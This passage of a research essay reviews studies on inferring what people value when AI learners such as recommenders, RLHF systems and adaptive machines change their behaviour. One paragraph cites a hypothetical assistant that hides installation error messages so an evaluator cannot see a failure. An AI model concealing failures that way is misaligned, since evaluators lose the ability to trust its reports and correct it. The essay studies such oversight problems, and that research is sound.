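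In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case, in which a system influences a person, perhaps with manipulative advertising, and she starts to act differently. On one account, she has a new reward function and pursues it rationally. On another, her reward function is unchanged and the system has overridden her behavior. Both accounts predict everything she does, before and after the influence. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to call it overriding when a system puts someone in a situation where her behavior scores poorly on her own reward function. This definition is useful, but it applies only after someone has decided which reward function is hers.

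### What bets leave open

Economists found a related gap in the theory of betting. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices among bets, provided those choices satisfy certain axioms. His construction assumes that a prize is worth the same to her whichever event occurs. Jacques Drèze, Edi Karni and others studied what happens without that assumption, when utility is "state-dependent".

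Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if the summer is dry and one that pays $10 if it is wet. She may think dry and wet summers are equally likely and value $10 the same in both. Or she may think a dry summer has only a 25% chance but value $10 three times as much in one, because her crops fail. The two bets would still be worth the same to her, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. If the second explanation has her valuing every prize three times as much in a dry summer, both explanations predict the same ranking of all possible bets, so offering her more bets can't show which is right.

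In general, the ranking of bets stays the same if one multiplies the utility of every prize in some event by a positive number, divides the event's probability by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This makes precise Hausman's point that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. The listener's equation has the same weakness even if she never behaves strategically, because only the product *v*·*q* affects her choices. A listener with *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.5 behaves just like one with *v* = 1 and *q* = 1.

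Drèze and Karni both looked for further evidence that would separate how likely a person thinks an event is from how much she values money if it happens. Drèze considered people who can influence which event occurs. The farmer might irrigate, for example, and her choices about irrigation provide information that her bets don't. Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, added people's preferences in hypothetical situations where the probabilities are given. If we ask the farmer which bet she would want if dry and wet summers were equally likely, her answer shows how much more she values money in a dry summer.

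### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

If an observer knows what someone wants, that person's choices can show what they believe. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed whether top players aimed their serves to the receiver's left, right or body. It estimated how often each kind of serve succeeded at each score and used those estimates to calculate the best choice of directions. Rafael Nadal was winning 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic. With the best choices he would have won 91.5%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt.

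To find out why such good players were giving up so much, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which the server tries to win but acts on his beliefs about how well each serve will work. The estimated beliefs differed from the actual success rates. The researchers conclude that mistaken beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses explain most of the loss, and that the players were choosing nearly as well as they could given those beliefs.

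The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead one assumes players plan. Andy Murray won 72% of his service games against Djokovic. If he plans for the whole service game, his serves imply beliefs that give him only a 58% chance of winning it. If he plans only for the current point, the implied chance is 72%. Of the ten pairings that Anderson and colleagues examined most closely, the whole-game planning model fitted best in only one. So even with a known goal, they had to consider several models of how players choose their serves before they could say much about the players' beliefs.

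The inferred beliefs also depend heavily on the assumed goal. If a tennis player enjoys hitting aces for their own sake, a model in which he cares only about winning will represent that enjoyment as a mistaken belief about which serves succeed. Tennis has rules that define winning, but listening to music has no agreed goal, so a researcher who wanted to infer a listener's beliefs in the same way would first have to assume one.

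The reverse inference, from known beliefs to values, works only sometimes. Lang and colleagues study people who compare two pieces of an AI system's work but see only part of what the system did. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees no errors thinks it equally likely that the installation worked and that the assistant concealed a failure. Her feedback then depends only on the average value of those two outcomes. If success were worth two points more to her and concealed failure two points less, she would make the same choices. Lang and colleagues show that, when beliefs are known, feedback sometimes determines the total value of every course of events up to a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback one collects.

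### Inferring values from two environments

Changing the environment separated Ana from Bea. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who can watch the same subject in a series of environments. Some ambiguity about the subject's rewards doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward or measuring rewards in other units changes no behavior in any environment. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state can remove the remaining ambiguity with a small number of environments. The method fails only for a subject who is indifferent to everything, because she might behave in any way, including like someone with preferences.

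Cao and colleagues prove that if a person chooses according to the softmax model and has the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, her behavior in the two determines those rewards up to a constant. The environments may differ in how actions lead to new states or in how much the person discounts the future.

Behavior in each environment leaves one unknown number per state, so with 10 states, two environments leave 20 unknowns. The rewards must be the same in both environments for all 30 combinations of state and action, which gives 30 equations. These can determine the rewards only up to a constant, because behavior doesn't reveal a constant added to every reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this is possible exactly when 2|*S*| − 1 of the equations are independent, where |*S*| is the number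 of states. Here that means 19. If the two environments are too similar, many of the 30 equations repeat one another and fewer than 19 are independent.

For Ana, one period with learning on and another with learning off would be enough to recover all her rewards, apart from the constant. With learning off, she finishes 73% of pop songs, so finishing one is worth 1 more to her than skipping it. With learning on, she finishes 38%, and the difference of 1.5 in log-odds must come from what she expects to happen next. Since β is 0.75, a flooded feed must lower her reward by 2 per step.

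In practice the environments should differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that when they barely differ, small errors in measuring behavior can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose the service weakens learning slightly instead of switching it off, so that a listener's choice has nine tenths of its former influence on the next feed. Ana then finishes 41% of pop songs and Bea still finishes 38%. Telling those figures apart would take a lot of songs, and a busy month could easily hide the difference.

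The bigger difficulty is the assumption, which Amin and Singh also make, that the person has the same rewards in both environments. An analyst studying what a recommender did to a listener already has two environments, the service before deployment and the service after it. They differ in the right way, because nothing was learning from her before deployment, so it would be natural to apply the theorem to the 73% and the 38%.

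Suppose the analyst assumes that the listener's values haven't changed, but she has in fact become Bea. She used to get 1 from finishing a pop song and now loses 0.5, and she has never thought about the recommender. The theorem requires a single reward function for both periods, and Ana's meets that requirement. Because the analyst has ruled out a change in values, he can explain the skipping only as strategy. He will conclude that she still loves pop and skips it so that it won't flood her feed, and his model will fit every song in the record.

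The analyst can sometimes tell from the data that one of his assumptions is false. Cao and colleagues allow for the possibility that no single reward function fits both environments. In the example with two feeds, one can fit both only if the drop in log-odds is the same whether the feed is mixed or flooded. If the listener had gone off pop only when the feed was flooded, the two drops would differ. The false assumption might not be the one about values, though, because the theorem also assumes that she knows how her choices affect the feed, and a false belief about that could produce the same mismatch. If she had simply gone off pop in both feeds, the analyst would see no mismatch.

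It is safer to make both observations after deployment, with learning on for one week and off for the next, and to make sure the person knows which week is which. The analyst still has to assume that the person's values stay the same, but only for those two weeks.

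## Laboratory experiments in which people are assigned a goal

In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign people a goal instead of guessing it, and can pay them according to how well they meet it. If the system then changes and people behave differently, the cause is probably a change in what they believe or how they are trying to influence the system, because their goal is the same. In the listener's equation, the experimenter fixes *v* and leaves *q* and *s* free, so these experiments measure how much behavior can change while values stay the same.

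### Keeping a bar small

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked people to keep a bar on a computer screen as small as possible by moving a cursor left or right. (*Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper in 2025.) The cursor's position *h* runs from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. The bar's height also depends on a second number, *m*, which a machine sets and the participant never sees. The bar grows with the person's cost,

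½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125,

while the machine's program tries to lower a different cost,

½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

The person's cost is zero when *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.7, and the machine's cost is zero when both numbers are zero. Each controls only one number, so the outcome depends on how they respond to each other.

For a fixed *m*, the bar is smallest at *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. For a fixed *h*, the machine's cost is lowest at *m* = *h*. Both conditions hold only when *h* and *m* are both −0.2. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own action.

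If the machine copies the cursor instantly, moving the cursor changes both numbers. Substituting *m* = *h* into the person's cost gives 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. A person who settles there has reached a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side (the leader) picks its best action given how the other will respond. Her cost is 0.080, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium.

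Chasnov and colleagues tested this with 20 people. The machine moved *m* a fraction of the way toward *h* 60 times a second. The fraction took one of seven values, from 0, which kept *m* at −0.2, to 1, which made *m* copy the cursor. Each person played two 40-second trials at each fraction, in random order, and the program sometimes swapped left and right so that nobody could memorize the best spot. People's typical positions didn't differ significantly from −0.2 when the machine stood still, or from 0.2 when it copied them. Making the machine faster, by using a larger fraction, had moved people by about a fifth of the window's width, although their instructions were the same.

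A value learner that assumed people put the cursor where they like it would infer that their preferences between left and right had changed. Giving the learner *m* would not prevent this mistake if it still ignored the machine's reactions. When *m* is 0.2, a person who treats *m* as fixed should put the cursor at about −0.07, so the learner would take her observed position of 0.2 as evidence of a new preference for the right.

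Participants may not have been steering the machine deliberately, or even have realized that it was reacting. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who nudges the cursor, watches the cost and moves in whichever direction lowers it, adapting more slowly than the machine does. This was enough to reproduce the shift. People can therefore reach the same result as someone acting strategically, without understanding how the system works.

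### Machines that adjust how they respond

In another experiment, with 20 new participants, the machine also estimated how people reacted to it. It set *m* to a multiple of *h* in one trial, added a small constant in the next, and compared the results. The multiple started at 1. In theory, at that value people's positions fall by 0.2 for each unit that *m* rises, and the machine's best reply is to raise the multiple to 1.17. People react differently to the new multiple, so the machine raises it again, to 1.26, and so on toward 1.35.

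The end point is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each side's assumption about how the other reacts is correct and each does the best it can given that assumption. After ten rounds, people's reactions matched the prediction, but their positions had moved only part of the way from 0.2 to the predicted 0.28.

A third experiment used a simpler method and had more troubling results. The machine tried two slightly different multiples in successive trials, checked which gave it the lower cost, and adjusted the multiple in that direction. This should lead it to 5/11. At that multiple, the terms in the person's cost that are proportional to *h* cancel out, so the bar grows whichever way she moves from the center. She stays at zero, where the machine's cost is lowest. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a response rule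 that makes the other side's best action the one that suits the leader.

| Equilibrium | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

After ten rounds, people's positions didn't differ significantly from zero, but the difference was close to significant (*P* = 0.07), and the machine's multiple had not quite reached 5/11. The rounds came in a fixed order, so boredom or practice might also have shifted people's positions. But Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine different targets for the machine, and people's behavior shifted toward those targets, which boredom wouldn't explain.

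The machine used a formula that adjusted one number, without estimating what people wanted. It still moved people to the outcome that was best for it, which left them worse off than when they started. So a change in behavior can benefit a system's operator even if the system hasn't changed anyone's values.

### Changing the display, and removing the machine

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, ran a two-dimensional version of the game and found the same shift when the machine adapted faster. They then gave 30 other people a different display, a grid of dots around the cursor shaded to show the cost at nearby positions. These people's choices were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium.

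The dots showed the cost of each position if the machine stayed where it was. Someone who trusted them would act as if the machine would not react, which is how people behave at a Nash equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the dots most when the machine was slow and its reactions were hard to anticipate. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the task's wording changed along with the display. One group had to keep a circle small, and the other had to keep a color light.

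Estimates of a person's goal can also change while the task stays the same. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot helped 20 people with a wrist-movement task and estimated their cost functions as they moved. For one representative participant, a cost estimate rose in each assisted trial and settled after about 20 seconds. The estimate started at a preset value, so the rise may show only that the robot was learning and isn't evidence that the participant's goal changed.

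What people learn from a machine can persist after the machine is removed. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which each generation of players learned a scored task from earlier ones. In some groups, the first learners could learn from machine players, and their odds of making a machine-like move were about three times those of players in all-human groups. Three generations later, the odds were still nearly twice those in all-human groups. Everyone was playing for points throughout, so the lasting change was in how they pursued the goal.

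### Doing a task and teaching it

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. For *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues had 60 people cross small grids. Reaching the goal earned them 10 points, worth two cents each, and stepping on an orange, purple or cyan tile either had no effect or lost them 2 points, depending on the color. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes the experiment and reanalyzes its data.

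Some participants only had to cross the grid. Others learned that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These teachers more often walked over several safe colors, and they looped over safe tiles repeatedly. An observer who didn't know they were teaching might conclude from the loops that they liked purple. The tiles were worth the same to both groups, but a teacher's route could also earn money through what it taught, which is the role of *s* in the listener's equation.

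Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake ordinary behavior for teaching or to mistake teaching for ordinary behavior. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching picks either at random, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

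Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be forbidden as allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she isn't teaching, its probability that grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it assumes she is teaching, that probability rises to 1. The first assumption leaves the robot less sure of the right conclusion than it should be if she is teaching, and the second may leave it certain of something false if she isn't.

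Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the person and the robot receive the same payoff, a robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behavior does at least as well as one that mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching. When the person isn't teaching, a robot that assumes ordinary behavior does at least as well as one that expects teaching. If the person starts to teach the first robot, the result stays the same or improves, because Milli and Dragan define a teacher as someone whose behavior helps that robot at least as much as ordinary behavior does. The proof doesn't cover a streaming service that earns money when people listen longer than they would like, because its payoff differs from theirs.

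In Ho's data, the robot that took behavior at face value even did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that people given the same instructions behaved differently. For only 70.0% of the teachers, a model of teaching described their behavior better than a model of ordinary behavior did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, still too high to explain its poor performance with real people.

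Giving the robot a more accurate model of behavior didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals. Suppose some actions reveal a person's goal and others fit two goals. A model can gain accuracy by better predicting the revealing actions, even though those would have revealed the goal anyway. The same model can misjudge which goal makes the ambiguous actions more likely. This also matters for recommenders, because their operators usually judge a model by how well it predicts clicks.

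The robots in the 2019 analysis were small programs choosing among eight possible sets of tile values. We can infer little about current assistants from these programs' accuracy, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of program.

### Working out what people wrongly believe about a device

The tennis study inferred players' beliefs by assuming that they wanted to win. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, similarly used assigned goals to infer how people think a device moves. Their algorithm takes the rewards as known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually infers them, and looks for a set of expected effects that would make the person's actions nearly the best available.

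One goal usually isn't enough to show how a person thinks the controls work. Someone who has to steer a cart to a target on the right may keep pressing the left button because she thinks the controls are reversed, or because she thinks the left button moves the cart right and the right button does nothing. If she then presses the right button to reach a target on the left, only the first explanation still works. With a single task, an algorithm can also explain nearly any behavior by assuming that the person expects whatever she does to take her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. They also tried limiting the possible mistakes by assuming that people expect each action to have the real effect of one of the available actions.

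In one experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. An algorithm found a version of the game's physics that explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. Software could then work out where a player expected a keypress to send the craft and choose the action that would actually send it there. In a separate simulation, a learner inferred people's rewards accurately when it used estimates of what they believed their actions would do, but not when it assumed they knew the true effects.

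The method assumes that a person's beliefs about the device don't change while the algorithm is estimating them. That is reasonable for a practiced operator but less so for a beginner. Reddy and colleagues also note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs is then usually too hard in practice.

### Different preferences from the same rewards

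Many AI developers train systems by asking people which of two behaviors they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers without changing their goals. They taught participants the point values in a game about a delivery vehicle, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

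Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. A vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On route A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, so it has −1 points and is eight moves away. On route B, it makes three moves toward the destination, so it has −3 points and is two moves away. Route A has more points so far, but finishing from there would bring its total to 41, compared with 45 for route B. A participant who wants as many points as possible can reasonably prefer either route, depending on whether she compares the points so far or how well the vehicle was driven.

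Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 people the points each route had earned and 43 people its "regret", meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A control group of 42 saw neither number. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the preferences of both groups that saw them fit the measure shown significantly better than the control group's did. If someone switched from route A to route B after seeing the regret figures, an RLHF system that assumed people compare the points earned so far would misread the switch, perhaps as a sign that she had stopped caring about coins.

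Displaying these numbers requires knowing the true rewards, which developers normally don't know. The researchers therefore also taught people to calculate one of the two measures themselves, with ten participants in each condition. This again changed their preferences significantly. When participants moved on to a new spaceship game with different rewards, training in counting points still had an effect, but training in calculating regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning a harder calculation and then a second game tired people out. Rewording the question alone also changed answers significantly in some cases.

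Training people to match a learner's assumptions didn't always improve what it learned. After the regret training, a learner that assumed people judge by regret was more likely to find rewards that led to nearly the best possible behavior. Teaching people to count points made their answers fit the points model better, but the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

### Whether people adopt the goal

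All of these conclusions depend on people adopting the goal they are given. Chasnov and colleagues paid every participant a flat $2, so only the instructions gave them a reason to care about the bar. One participant commented afterward that the task was "abusable" by keeping the cursor still. Most people must have made some effort, since they ended up close to positions the researchers had calculated from the assigned cost. Ho's participants had money at stake, but reaching the goal was worth only 20 cents.

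Someone who only partly adopts an assigned goal also weighs effort, boredom and curiosity. If a new version of the system makes the task more tiring, she may try less hard, and an analyst who assumes she is pursuing only the assigned goal will attribute the change to her beliefs or strategy. The regret training may have had this problem. Varying the order of conditions, as in the experiment on machine speed, guards against fatigue that builds up over a session, but not against a condition that is tiring in itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who failed checks of understanding and attention. These checks can catch participants who don't know what a coin is worth, but people who know and don't care can still pass them.

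The design also can't detect a real change in values, because it assumes that values stay fixed. If a participant came to like the right side of the screen, her drift would count as an error in minimizing the bar under Chasnov's equations. The experiments also don't show how often behavior outside the laboratory changes for reasons other than values. They last minutes and use goals that participants didn't have before they arrived, whereas participants in the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues had their own tastes.

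## Experiments that change what people believe about the learning system

When people bring their own tastes to an experiment, the researcher doesn't know what they value but can still vary what they believe about the learner. Suppose a streaming service plays the same songs to everyone, but tells a random half of its listeners that it learns from their skips and the other half that it doesn't. Random assignment should give the two groups similar tastes, so if the first group skips more, the natural explanation is that some listeners skip songs to steer the service. In the listener's equation, being told that the service learns should change *s* but not *v* or *q*.

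### Naive and strategic users

Cen and colleagues derive this test from their model of naive and strategic users. If responding to item *Z* with behavior *B* gives a user a payoff *U*(*Z*, *B*), the naive user makes each payoff as large as she can, while the strategic user maximizes the expected value of

Σ *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ),

where the sum runs over all *T* rounds, given what she believes about the algorithm.

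Suppose a listener gets a payoff of 1 from finishing a pop song and 0 from skipping it. She believes that finishing it will fill the rest of the session with pop, lowering her payoff from each later song by 0.3. With three songs left, finishing would lower her later payoff by 0.9 in total, so she finishes. With four left, it would lower it by 1.2, so she skips. If she believed that the service ignored what she finished, she would finish the song however many were left. A naive listener would finish it in every case.

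A strategic user, unlike a naive one, may therefore behave differently when her beliefs about the algorithm change or when her responses affect more or fewer later rounds.

### The music-player experiment

To test both predictions, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was extreme, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player drew the songs at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres, so participants' actions didn't affect which songs came next.

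At the start, some participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The rest read that the researchers wanted to learn what music people in general like. The promise of recommendations gave the first group a longer horizon (*T* in the model).

In the first session, everyone was told to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third received no new information. The study crossed these three conditions with the two accounts of its purpose, which made six groups.

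Participants who read that likes matter gave a like or dislike to an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time matters. The table compares participants who read each description with those who got no new information, and participants who were promised recommendations with those who weren't.

| Outcome | Likes count | Listening time counts | Promise of recommendations |
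|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No significant change | No significant change | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player | No significant change | No significant change | 6.9 more |
| Average listening time per song | No significant change | No significant change | Shorter |
| Variation in listening time | Smaller (*P* = 0.06) | Larger (*P* = 0.06) | Smaller |

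The results for listening time are weak. Cen and colleagues expected strategic users to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would make listening times vary more without necessarily changing the average. The variation did increase for people who read that listening time counts, but the increase wasn't quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

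The promise of recommendations had broader effects. Among participants who were promised them, 63% spent less than 30 seconds on the average song, compared with 54% of those who weren't. Cen and colleagues think these participants moved quickly through the songs to give the algorithm more feedback, even though they enjoyed the songs less as a result. But someone who has just read about a music discovery algorithm may also expect the next song to suit her better. That belief about the options would make her skip sooner, and the gap between the groups would partly reflect *q* instead of *s*.

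The model also suggests that the descriptions should matter more to people who expect recommendations. The experiment didn't detect such a difference. Participants who read about likes rated nearly twice as many songs as those who read about listening time, whether or not they expected recommendations. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the descriptions changed behavior even among people who expected no recommendations and so had no obvious reason to steer the algorithm.

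### Whether participants were obliging the researchers

One possible reason is experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and do it. Someone who reads that the algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to press the button. Pressing it takes almost no effort and needn't affect her enjoyment of the song, so even a slight wish to help could change how often she does it.

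Cen and colleagues argue that demand can't be the main explanation. Their best evidence is the effect of the promise. Each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, so she could hardly have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The promise also increased clicks on controls the instructions never mentioned, such as pause and rewind, which makes it less likely that participants were simply following instructions. Still, a participant told that an algorithm is trying to learn her tastes may well conclude that the researchers want plenty of feedback.

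Cen and colleagues also point out that people who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't cover the buttons. These people could be strategic users who have decided that likes no longer count, or obedient participants concentrating on what they were told about. The paper also cites the reverse pattern, that people who read about likes varied their listening time less, but this is one of the results with a *P* value of 0.06.

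Their remaining argument is that people of different ages responded differently, although the instructions had nothing to do with age. The promise added 5.6 fast skips among participants under 35 and only 1.3 among older ones (*P* = 0.03). But the age differences in likes and other clicks weren't significant, and a wish to please need not take the same form at every age.

A comparison by music use gives the strategic explanation some further support. The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who often use services like Spotify, and 1.5 among those who rarely do (*P* = 0.03). Frequent listeners presumably care more about good recommendations, though they may also have stronger habits. Demand probably doesn't explain all of the results, but it could explain much of the gap between 11.7 and 6.4.

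### What participants said they do

After the sessions, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with the songs. Those who read about likes were 23 percentage points more likely to say so than those who received no new information, and those who read about listening time were 16 points more likely. But people who reported no change also used the buttons more after reading about likes and less after reading about listening time, so some of them may have adapted without noticing.

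Cen and colleagues also asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. They had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is rough because its standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behavior, which may have prompted people to recall or report more of it.

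The answers are more useful as examples of how strategy can distort a record. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment, but clicked "like" anyway to get more punk. Another likes YouTube videos she doesn't enjoy, and dislikes ones she does, so that the site won't pigeonhole her. Others use a private browsing mode or keep several accounts. A learner that treats every like as a sign of enjoyment would overestimate the first participant's taste for the song.

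### Changing one's behavior to teach an AI

People may also try to influence what a system does for others. In a survey of 100 users of streaming, social media and music platforms, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to affect other people's feeds. In the music experiment, the participants who expected no recommendations believed the researchers were learning what music people in general like. Some of them may have wanted to influence what the researchers learned, which would help explain why the descriptions affected them too.

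*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people would give up money to teach an AI to be fair. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants played 24 rounds as the second player and received offers of $1 to $6. Some had read that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than a control group that had read nothing about training.

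A strategic user in Cen's sense might reject unfair offers to get better ones later. In another experiment, though, participants who read that only other people would face the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves. Treiman and colleagues concluded that people will give up money to make an AI fair to others. The sums were small. A participant's bonus was 5% of what she earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost her at most 15 cents.

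In a later experiment, planning and fairness called for different choices. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a follow-up session. A participant who would make the later proposals herself could have earned more by accepting low offers, because she would have received the money and the AI would have learned to accept low offers from her. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on calculation.

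A changed description can change behavior without anyone planning ahead. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), WashU's account of the work, quotes Kool, one of the researchers, as saying of the participants, "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences." In the 2023 experiments, the training groups also saw a webcam icon in every round, which the control group didn't. Feeling watched may have made fairness more important to them for the moment, as sweetness becomes more important to Dietrich and List's cake eater on some days. Random assignment ensures that the groups start out with similar values, but the description could still affect more than their strategy.

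### Habits that outlast the learner

People can also keep behaving differently after the reason for the change is gone. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. According to the news site GovTech, participants returned two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept playing the same way. The researchers concluded that the behavior had become habitual.

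Other possible explanations are that some people doubted the training had stopped, wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or had come to care more about fairness. An observer who saw only the second session, when no AI was learning from either group, would see one group reject more unfair offers than the other and might easily conclude that the groups had different values. A streaming service that switched off learning for a week could make the same mistake if a listener's habit of skipping lasted longer than the week.

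Habits also affect the control group. Cen and colleagues asked participants who received no new information to behave as they would on Spotify, so anyone who usually tries to steer Spotify's recommendations probably did so in the control group too. Participants who read that listening time counts used likes and dislikes less than the control group did, which suggests that the control group already assumed that likes matter. Comparing a strategic group with a partly strategic one understates the effect of strategy.

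### Telling people what a chat assistant remembers

Researchers have also varied what people believe about a chat assistant's memory. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 people talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to a random half as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared, and to the rest as a friendly stranger that would forget it. Both versions asked the same questions, about hobbies in one session and loneliness in the other.

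People talking about loneliness rated their comfort higher with the forgetful chatbot than with the one that remembered (5.98 versus 5.53 out of 7). The difference was clear only when loneliness came up in the first session. People's ratings of their own honesty didn't differ significantly, and neither did the length of their answers, which averaged 84 words with the forgetful chatbot and 71 with the other. One participant who had the chatbot that remembered did write that "I kept some responses vague" about personal relationships.

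These results don't show that people talk to an assistant the same way whether or not it remembers them. Nearly everyone rated their own honesty close to the top of the scale, which left little room for the ratings to differ between the two chatbots, and word counts don't measure how much someone is holding back. The chatbots also differed in more than memory. One called itself a companion and the other a stranger, and only the companion displayed the previous day's conversation. These differences could have affected how comfortable people felt, even if people weren't thinking about what the chatbot would do with their answers.

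In a setting closer to everyday use, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students do tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing documents on a simulated ChatGPT (*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*). In the first session, the students focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain personal details. It offered to remove or disguise the details and gave shortcuts to two settings, one to stop ChatGPT from using conversations for training and one to turn off its memory. The students then did more to protect the information.

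The panel may have reminded the students that the system learns from what they type. It also warned them about specific details and made hiding those details easy, so they might have done the same if they had been worried only about a data leak. Every student used the version without the panel first, and there was no control group. The experiment suggests that people often don't think about what an assistant learns until something reminds them. If so, a new notice on the screen may change what people type without changing what they want from the assistant.

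### Learning about an algorithm by using it

Users of real platforms rarely read a description of the algorithm and mostly form their beliefs about it by using it. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) had people compare two algorithms by using them. Participants first stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to an even chance of $10 or nothing, which Schleef used to estimate each person's attitude to risk. Participants then chose from lists of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with various probabilities.

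One algorithm selected and ordered the lotteries by their estimated value to the participant. The other used that value minus the lottery's average cost to the platform, with both put on a common scale. For someone who disliked risk, this second algorithm favored safe lotteries with low average payouts. Each participant had ten rounds with each algorithm, in random order. Participants saw them labeled "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", with no explanation of how they differed.

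In the analysis of 284 people, participants chose the top lottery in 44.6% of rounds with the first algorithm and 21.3% with the second. With the second, they also chose lotteries worth about 70 cents less on average. A value learner that used data on the chosen lotteries but not the lists could wrongly infer that people cared less about money.

The change in behavior wasn't strategic in Cen's sense, because the lists depended only on the initial question about risk and no later choice could affect them. The change may not have required new beliefs either. The second algorithm often put something other than the participant's best option at the top, so a person who carefully read all ten lotteries would have chosen the top one less often without forming any opinion of the algorithm. Schleef did find that people slowed down when the algorithm changed, which suggests they noticed. But they spent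 about 18 seconds per round with either algorithm, so they don't seem to have learned to trust the better one enough to save time.

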